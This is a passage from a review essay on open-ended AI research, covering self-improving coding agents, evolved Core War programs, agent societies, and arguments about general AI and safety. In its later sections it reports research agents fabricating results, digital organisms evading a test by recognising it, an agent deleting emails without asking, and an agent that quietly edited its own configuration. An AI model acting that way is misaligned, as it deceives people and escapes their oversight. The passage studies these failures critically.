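Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations in which they assumed that agents would learn every task. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the model generated tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving targets, as well as tasks such as fetching objects from connected rooms.

They then did five shorter runs with real training, using a simulated robot that could move forward or back, turn, jump or do nothing. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one more. Fifty people who judged the agents' attempts agreed with the automatic check 72.7 per cent of the time, so the number of successes is approximate.

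The researchers compared OMNI-EPIC with two controls, one without the archive and one without the request for interesting tasks. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into a point on a plane, divided the plane into squares and counted the occupied ones. OMNI-EPIC filled more squares than either control, and they report this as significant at *p* < 0.05 on three runs per method. But with so few runs, the exact form of their test can't give a value below 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

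The trained runs provide better evidence of progress. Here the researchers used Enhanced POET's count of environments created and solved, but included only tasks that a language model found interesting compared with earlier ones. The count rose throughout the runs and ended higher than in the controls. However, the measure wasn't neutral, because a language model proposed the tasks, filtered them and helped to score them. This put the control in which the model was never asked for interesting tasks at a disadvantage. ASAL's scores depend on a trained model in a similar way. The runs were also very short. The original POET's count rose for a long time before it levelled off, so a count that is still rising after a couple of dozen tasks is little evidence that the system won't stagnate.

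Faldor and colleagues aim for what Clune calls Darwin Completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. They acknowledge that the simulator prevents this for now, and suggest letting the model write new simulators, which would remove the limit on what the system can express. But the growing strings had no such limit either, and nothing guided them toward interesting results, whereas OMNI-EPIC gets that guidance from human writing.

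### Worlds made from video

A world model can generate an environment without writing any code. It predicts how a scene will change in response to a user's actions and draws the result. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background. Google DeepMind's Genie series began with two-dimensional worlds. Google DeepMind (2024) then trained Genie 2 on a large video dataset to produce three-dimensional ones, and said it could offer future agents a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds". Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that the third model generated worlds in real time, at 24 frames per second.

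The latest version of Genie appeared in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes photorealistic worlds made from text and image prompts. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, and that a Gemini model guides complicated events by breaking them into steps. Only selected testers had access at first, but on 18 November Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

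A model that generates worlds, such as Genie 3, can supply a huge variety of settings without anyone listing obstacles, which POET and XLand could not do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, into worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals. The goals had to come from outside Genie 3, which only simulates the results of the agent's actions. An open-ended system would need another part to choose goals and check whether the agent had reached them, as OMNI-EPIC does.

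Generated worlds are less suitable as places for evolution to happen. Chromaria's creatures can use the bodies of earlier ones only because those bodies stay put. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). A castle might have gained a tower when a visitor returns. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also listed complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem for Genie 3, and said that agents could perform only a limited range of actions. New objects and weather came mainly from a person's typed requests. Creatures in such a world could hardly meet Soros and Stanley's second condition, that they create opportunities for one another.

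In Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Parker-Holder said that nobody would train an agent only in Genie 3, although it could already reveal unsafe behaviour. Longer memory may remove some of Genie 3's limits. But a world model would still be of little use for Bedau's sixth problem, because it has no list of laws that a researcher could change between runs.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

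OMNI-EPIC's archive grows while the model that proposes the tasks stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine also partly changes the system that does the inventing. It takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) tested each change instead.

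The program evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model with fixed weights and the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. A run starts with an archive containing one simple agent. At each iteration, the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well on a coding benchmark and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and edits its own software to add it. The program tests the resulting agent and archives it if it can still edit code. Even agents that score poorly stay in the archive and have some chance of becoming parents.

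Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Scores were lower when the original agent made all the modifications, and when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive. The second comparison is evidence from a practical task for Stanley's advice to keep stepping stones.

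It is weaker support for searching without an objective, because the benchmark score helped decide which agents reproduced. That score can't exceed 100 per cent, so the system has a ceiling, as the strings of 20 bits do. The agents' inventions were better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a form of peer review, all of which human programmers already had. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the language model or let the system change how it manages the archive and picks parents, leaving both for later work.

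Some successors relax these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole branch of the family tree is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and calls the result "fully open-ended". That claim is too strong, because making every part editable removes a barrier to continued innovation but doesn't show that innovation continues.

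The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and academic colleagues released in 2024, applies a similar loop to machine-learning research. A language model proposes an idea, searches the literature for precedents, edits and runs code, writes a paper and reviews it. Each paper cost less than $15, and the system could draw on an archive of its earlier ideas when proposing new ones. In 2025 a second version wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough with human reviewers to be accepted. The first version's developers noted that different runs, and even different language models, often produced very similar ideas, which is the clearest sign of stagnation. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested that version, its literature search also labeled well-known techniques as new, and the archive can't steer the system away from existing work that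 the search misses.

### Programs at war

None of these systems has competitors that change what each other needs, as foxes and rabbits do. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied such an arms race in Core War, a 1984 game. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can overwrite a rival's code, copy itself to many places or scan the memory for enemies.

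Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior, evolves a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. In each round, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, edits warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes.

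In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-designed ones. A warrior the language model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7 per cent of the human designs on average. A set of eight attempts included a winner against 22.1 per cent of them, and the evolved set included a winner against 89.1 per cent, or 96.3 per cent counting ties. However, each evolved warrior was a specialist, and on average it beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human designs.

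This is the best evidence so far that selection can take a language model well beyond what it produces unaided. But the comparison was unequal, because evolution had 1,000 iterations for each opponent while the unaided model had eight attempts in all. Some of the gain may have come simply from trying more programs.

The second experiment ran the full arms race from 96 different starting warriors. Later champions beat or tied with a larger share of 317 human-designed warriors that they hadn't met in training. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against these opponents, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. This convergence bears on Bedau's question about what is inevitable, but the same language model wrote the mutations in every run, so the resemblance may partly reflect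 that model's biases.

Behaviour also changed less from round to round as the race went on, partly because of the design, in which the newest champion is one of ten opponents in round 10 and would be one of a hundred in round 100. But when warriors had to beat only the latest champion, the runs contained many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Remembering ten champions cut the number of cycles by 77 per cent. An arms race can therefore keep a population changing while it merely cycles or moves towards one all-purpose strategy. The trend towards a single strategy was weak, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

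### A society that leaves notes

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, culture is meant to evolve. Twenty agents, each controlled by a language model, live on a 50-by-50 grid. They must find food, they die after at most 100 steps, and they can spend energy to produce a child that inherits their personality scores with mutations. They can also leave written notes, which other agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy. The language model never learns, so anything that accumulates over generations must accumulate mainly in the notes.

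After each run, a different language model, called the AI Anthropologist, scores every note for novelty from 0 to 5 and identifies which earlier notes influenced it. The experiment had eight conditions, each with five runs of up to 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for six of the conditions.

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
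| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions urge creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents remember 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents remember 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |

The agents' notes included food maps, rules for sharing energy and a guide that assigned roles by personality. In one run, agents wrote an order for everyone to report to a command hub, manifestos for freedom in response, and a threat to punish unauthorised collaboration. The longest chain of influence in each standard run averaged 175 notes, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. The researchers conclude that the standard world supports open-ended cultural evolution, because new ideas persisted and agents elaborated on them.

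Several of the results suggest that the system produced little novelty. Most notes scored zero for novelty, and in the standard condition only 0.21 per cent scored above 4.2. Each note was scored only against earlier notes in the same run, so one that read "Hello, I'm alive!" got the full 5 points because it was among the first. A freedom manifesto or a collaboration wiki isn't new compared with everything people have written.

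Agents told to be creative wrote the most complex notes, as measured by vocabulary, grammar and information content. Their populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than one lifetime. The notes' complexity can't have built up over many generations, so most of it must have come from the language model and its instructions.

The control in which agents couldn't read notes was a good idea, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because chains of influence were bound to be short when agents never saw the notes. The populations in this control also survived longest, perhaps because the agents had less to process. The notes may have helped particular groups cooperate, but there is no sign that they helped populations persist, which is the kind of adaptive value Bedau's statistics are meant to detect.

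### Is building on human culture legitimate?

Channon's tests apply to self-contained systems, which run with no continuing input from people, nature or their products. A language model is a product of human culture, and these systems use one at every step, so they are not self-contained. The restriction matters because a program that downloaded each day's new patents into an archive would accumulate inventions for as long as people made them. Without the restriction, the program could be classified as open-ended, although the open-endedness belongs to the inventors.

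Unlike this program, a model with fixed weights stopped receiving material from outside when its training ended. If it only returned what it had absorbed, it would eventually run out of new material, though that could take a very long time. TerraLingua's agents use a model with 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The notes are at most 500 tokens long, or roughly 2 kilobytes of English, so 5,000 notes of that length total only about 10 megabytes. In the inequality that limits how complex a computed state can become, the weights count as part of the system's rule, so the limit starts out enormous. No run so far has been long enough to show whether the model is running out of new material.

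Others reply that culture is itself open-ended and that everyone who contributes to it borrows. *TerraLingua* draws on a standard account of how culture accumulates, in which people copy earlier work faithfully, keep the changes that help, and refine and combine them. Scientists build on what they were taught, and their discoveries still count as new. Faldor and colleagues model OMNI-EPIC on this process. A researcher reads part of the literature, has an idea and then checks whether it is new, and OMNI-EPIC does much the same with its archive. Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that some of its environments resemble ones in the training data, but they found no matches online and argue that the system would be useful even if there were some.

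They also suggest that a growing archive could lead a model well beyond its human data. Work with a fixed goal provides some support for this. Kumar and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models edit programs and automatic tests select among them. It discovered new, more efficient ways to multiply matrices. These methods weren't in any training set, so such systems can do more than return what people have written. But people chose the goals, and the process could still stop when those goals run out.

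The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A head start from human culture is no more objectionable for Stanley's purpose than a cell's inheritance from its ancestors, and his work on OMNI is consistent with this view. The head start matters a great deal to Bedau and Channon because they want an explanation. If OMNI-EPIC ran for a century without stalling, its success alone couldn't show whether the cause was its archive, its filter or the thousands of years of culture in the model.

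### Separating creation from recombination

Combining old parts doesn't disqualify a novelty, since evolution itself works largely by duplicating and reusing what it has. An experiment therefore has to ask where the parts came from and whether the process can make more of them. Core War would be a good place to try, with a newly invented set of instructions and rules of combat so that nobody has ever published a strategy for it. Researchers could then compare four versions that test the same number of programs:

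- a language model edits programs, and the winners go into an archive and become parents;
- the same language model writes programs from the manual, with no archive or selection;
- random mutation replaces the language model, and selection stays;
- a model trained only on randomly generated programs that run in the new language makes the edits, and selection stays.

If the second version found the same strategies as the first, the arms race would be adding nothing to the language model. If the first went further, selection would be producing something the model doesn't supply by itself. Kumar and colleagues note that a language model can speed up such searches by orders of magnitude, so the version with random mutation would need a much longer run. If it eventually reached the same strategies, human knowledge would have saved time without being the source of the discoveries.

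The last version matters because a language model can still borrow human ideas in an invented game. Even if it has never seen these instructions, it may have learned about decoys and ambushes from human text. A model trained on random programs would learn the grammar of the new language but no human ideas, so the difference between its results and those of the first version would measure what those ideas contribute. Researchers would also have to run each version until the supply of new strategies levelled off, then repeat the whole comparison with language models trained on more and less human text. If the plateau rose only with the amount of text, that would suggest borrowing. If the versions without human ideas kept finding new kinds of strategy after the others had levelled off, human culture would have limited the search as well as given it a head start.

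## Is open-endedness a route to general intelligence, and can it be kept safe?

Some researchers expect open-endedness to lead to general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people or more so. Stanley, Lehman and Soros made the mildest claim in a 2017 essay for O'Reilly, writing that open-endedness "could even be a path to AI, or the path to AI". In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune argued that a related kind of algorithm may be the fastest path. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* makes the boldest claim, that no AI could be superhuman without being open-ended.

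By then, research on open-endedness had moved from artificial life into AI companies. Clune wrote the 2019 paper while at Uber AI Labs and had joined OpenAI by 2020. Hughes and all seven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune contrasts two ways of building general AI. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one, such as memory, attention and planning, and must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn as much of this as possible for itself. It would need to search for the neural network's structure, improve how the network learns, and generate the environments it learns in. Clune considers the third task the hardest and regards POET as a first step towards it.

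Clune expects AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) to reach general intelligence first, mainly because of the history of machine learning. Computer vision programs once relied on features that engineers designed by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them. He also expects computing power to keep growing, and an AI-GA could easily use the extra power. He is very uncertain about the prediction, and says that even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of getting there first would justify a corresponding share of research.

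An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended. As Clune points out, it could be designed to pass the Turing test and then stop, while an open-ended system might compose new kinds of music forever without producing general AI. So evidence for one approach isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### How far does the precedent of evolution go?

Darwinian evolution started with simple replicators and eventually produced human minds. Clune calls this an existence proof and says no other approach is certain to work. Evolution is good evidence for the mildest claim, because it shows that a process can produce minds without aiming at them.

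The fact that evolution produced human intelligence tells us little about how likely that outcome was. Anyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where evolution produced a mind, so we would see the same history whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in a billion. Stephen Jay Gould doubted that replaying evolution would produce human-level intelligence again, and Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, found the evidence too mixed to settle the matter.

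The precedent of evolution doesn't support the claim about speed, because evolution took billions of years and, as Clune says, "unfathomable amounts of computation". He hopes to avoid most of that time and computation by working out what environments contributed to the growth of intelligence and leaving out the rest. But nobody has worked this out yet, and much the same problem has held back artificial life.

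It is hard to judge Clune's prediction against events since 2019. He was right that learned systems would keep replacing hand-designed ones. But the greatest progress came from foundation models trained on internet-scale data, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and not from algorithms that invent their own environments. Clune also allowed that the manual approach might need only a few simple parts, and said that this would validate the AI-GA approach. His prediction is therefore difficult to refute, because success by either route could count in its favour.

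The precedent also can't show that open-endedness is essential. The 2017 essay argues that nature is probably not the only possible open-ended system, just as birds aren't the only things that can fly. By the same reasoning, evolution need not be the only way to produce a mind.

Hughes and colleagues rely mainly on a different argument. By definition, a superhuman AI performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that couldn't do this would not be superhuman. They argue that a model trained once on a fixed dataset can't do it, because an observer who has learned the dataset will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They expected the gains from scaling up such training to level off soon. In their view, the fastest path to superhuman AI would resemble the scientific method, with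 models that form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

This argument starts with what one person can do and ends with what humanity has done over centuries. A system might beat every individual at every task it was given, yet do nothing when given none. Whether it is superhuman depends on whether choosing tasks counts as a task. If it does, the claim is true almost by definition and provides no method for building a superhuman system.

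The claim that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI also conflicts with the paper's own definition, which depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system's products might become too complex for people to understand, and that the system would then no longer be open-ended for them. Such a system could still be superhuman, so open-endedness for human observers can't be essential to every superhuman AI, though it may be essential to any that people could safely direct.

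### What the results of 2026 show

In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts it among dozens solved within a few months by AI or with its help.

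The models' success weakens strong versions of Stanley's stepping-stone argument, because AI reached ambitious goals that people had set in advance. But mathematicians had been developing stepping stones towards the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. OpenAI also released no result on about nine-tenths of the problems it tried, and some of those may need ideas that nobody has yet had a reason to look for.

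People chose the problems, and the answers were the kind a computer can check. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Checking doesn't help a system decide what to prove. A program could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on forever, producing correct theorems that nobody wants, much like the growing strings. Hughes and colleagues had already warned that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems.

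Scientific research is harder to check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a benchmark of 15 research projects. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents attempted every project with no time limit, starting from the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and the conditions. A submission had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions met all three requirements.

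Of these, 114 failed on honesty. Most often, the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty part on 11 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed it.

The overall score of zero partly reflects strict marking, since a submission had to satisfy every item on its list. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of satisfying each of 50 independent items would satisfy them all only 36 per cent of the time. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models tested. It graded every submission four times, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers. Repeated grading makes the verdicts more consistent, but doesn't remove any bias the model may have towards its own work.

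The scientists chose the directions, so this benchmark doesn't test whether AI can choose its own problems either. It comes closer than the mathematics did, because about half the projects had no single score to improve. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate, so it had to decide which experiments would answer the question. Lee and colleagues found that agents often narrowed the project without being told to, checked their own work too leniently and were too slow to abandon approaches that weren't working.

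Dishonest results are a more serious problem for an open-ended system than mediocre ones, because the system has to build on its earlier results. Suppose GPT-6 Astra wrote five papers, each relying on the one before, and each had an independent 11-in-15 chance of being honest. The chance that all five were honest would be only about 21 per cent. In mathematics, a proof checker can stop an error from spreading, but most sciences have no check that is as easy to run or as reliable.

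A direct test would have the agents propose the projects too. Researchers could mix these proposals with ones from scientists, ask other scientists to rank them without knowing who wrote which, and check years later which had led to further work. So far, AI has become superhuman at solving mathematical problems that people choose. Hughes and colleagues could fairly reply that their claim is about general ability, not mathematics alone. But the mathematical results show that a system can make major discoveries without choosing its own goals, so the case for open-endedness must depend on what happens when people run out of good problems to set.

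### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The first society will probably make much more progress, but it may also discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues see the same tension between creativity and control in open-ended AI, and offer few confident recommendations for resolving it.

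An open-ended search can depart from its designer's intentions at two points. First, the explicit incentives, which are what the program selects for, may differ from the designer's ideal objective, such as an intelligent machine that does no harm. The two are close in an ordinary search, since someone who wants an accurate classifier can select for accuracy, but in an open-ended search the explicit incentives are a guess about what will stimulate invention. Second, the agents that emerge may have incentives that differ from the explicit ones. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people want food and sex, and they can now satisfy those wants in ways that don't help them survive or reproduce, such as overeating or using contraception.

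Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this second gap is entirely bad. People can pursue justice, art and knowledge because they aren't bound to have as many children as possible, and in their view nearly everything of moral worth depends on this freedom. AI safety research, by contrast, usually tries to keep a machine's aims close to those its designers intended. The human example is less comforting when applied to AI, because humans are the ones who gained the freedom. A designer who wanted as many copies of human genes as possible would regard contraception as a failure, and people who built an AI with its own aims would be in that designer's position.

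Attempts to steer natural evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders chose the parents in every generation, whereas nobody chose which toads reproduced. This suggests that people can steer an evolving population while they control selection, but they give up that control in a self-contained world.

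### Populations that beat the test

Controlling selection isn't enough if the test has a loophole. Lehman, Clune and many colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions made the force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so they got perfect scores for landings that would have killed the pilot.

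Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and not copy themselves there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test and then copied themselves faster in the main world.

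The aircraft example could have come from any search with a badly written fitness function. Ofria's example is more relevant to open-ended systems, because he was only removing programs he didn't want, not rewarding a particular solution. His test became part of the environment that the population adapted to. A fixed safety check could similarly become less effective as the system it monitors continues to evolve.

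### Does learnability make a system safe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that researchers need to address these risks before open-ended AI is widely used. They adopt the definition based on novelty and learnability. Under this definition, an open-ended system's later products keep getting harder to predict, so a single safety test can't cover everything the system will produce.

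They also try to express this danger in a formula. Let *R<sub>t</sub>*(*A*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from a future product *A*, and let ε be the most harm anyone is willing to accept. A safety certificate fails if

*R<sub>t</sub>*(*A<sub>t′</sub>*) ≤ ε but *R<sub>t</sub>*(*A<sub>t*</sub>*) > ε, where *t* < *t′* < *t\**.

In words, one product looks safe but a later one doesn't. But both estimates come from the same observer at the same time. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If the observer estimates the risk at 0.5 per cent for next week's product and 3 per cent for next year's, the formula shows a failure, although the observer has already seen the danger. If the observer estimates 0.5 per cent for both, but next year's risk is really 3 per cent, the formula shows no failure. A more useful formula would compare today's estimate with a later one,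 made when the observer knows more.

Some of their examples aren't specific to open-endedness. One agent started deleting emails from a real inbox after its software compressed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The failure was serious, but the agent wasn't trying to invent anything. A more relevant example is an agent that reportedly set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own software by design, so similar changes could build up over generations.

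Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't derive this from their definition, and it can't apply to every improvement. Closing a security hole, for example, can make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive. The trade-off is more plausible once designers have made the easy improvements. Among other remedies, they suggest limiting how complex or novel each new product can be, which would give people more time to understand it but slow the system down.

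Hughes and colleagues see more overlap between safety and open-endedness. People can't guide a system if they don't understand what it produces, and such a system wouldn't count as open-ended for them. Research that makes these systems easier to understand would therefore serve both aims. They also want systems to alert people to unexpected results that may be important. These are sensible priorities, but meeting the definition doesn't make a system safe. A system doesn't stop running when people can no longer follow it. Even a system that people can follow may be dangerous. For example, it could produce a series of increasingly powerful bombs from which an engineering student could learn a great deal.

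Clune considers AI-GAs more dangerous than the manual approach. People would probably understand the resulting AI less well, its values would be less likely to match theirs, and it might appear suddenly when someone combined the right ingredients with enough computing power. He published the idea anyway because he thought society would pursue AI-GAs if they were the fastest path, and that it was better to be prepared. But if they aren't the fastest path, promoting them could draw researchers to a more dangerous approach they might otherwise ignore.

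### Problem 14 and evolved values

Bedau and colleagues divided the ethical issues in Problem 14, the last on their list, into four groups:

- the biosphere, which engineered organisms could change quickly and irreversibly if they reproduced and evolved on their own;
- human life, including our growing dependence on artificial life and its effect on how people think about life and death;
- new life forms, which people would have a responsibility to treat properly;
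- exploitation, including military and commercial uses that could create conflicts of interest for researchers.

Bedau and colleagues worried in 2000 about artificial organisms spreading through computer networks, and asked readers to imagine computer viruses that could evolve. The later papers on AI are more concerned with the goals an intelligent system produced this way might have. Clune also raises the possibility that an algorithm imitating evolution might cause simulated creatures to suffer, if they can feel anything. Evolution itself caused enormous suffering among animals before it produced human intelligence. Bedau and colleagues had noted that artificial life had no equivalent of the public rules for research on animals. They thought this might not matter much at the time, but would as the creatures became more sophisticated.

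In their 2017 essay, Stanley, Lehman and Soros suggest more hopefully that it may be easier to work out which environments would lead AI to evolve human-like values than to define those values mathematically. They imagine an artificial world where "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes", and point out that human values came from open-ended evolution.

Human cruelty came from the same process, and Clune warns that a competitive world could produce violent or deceptive AI because those traits help it win. Making the world more cooperative might not solve this, since cheats evolved in Tierra to exploit programs that copied themselves in groups. Agents that evolved to cooperate with one another might also have no inclination to cooperate with people, who were never part of their world. Sheth and colleagues similarly caution against relying on groups of AI agents to regulate themselves, since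 cooperation in a controlled setting may not carry over to a less restricted one.

The designer would need to know what kind of world produces good values and how to recognise them, but would no longer need to define them. Recognising them could be the harder part, because agents might cooperate only when they detected a test, just as Ofria's programs stopped copying themselves when they detected one.

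Researchers could still test the idea on a small scale. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a while, then copying it several times and continuing each copy with different random numbers, much as Lenski's team restarts evolution from frozen bacteria. They also suggest moving agents into a simulation with different physics. If agents in nearly every copy evolved to cooperate, and kept cooperating with strangers in the new simulation, designers would have some reason to trust the method. If cooperation evolved in only one copy out of twelve, as citrate use did in Lenski's populations, designers would be relying on luck.
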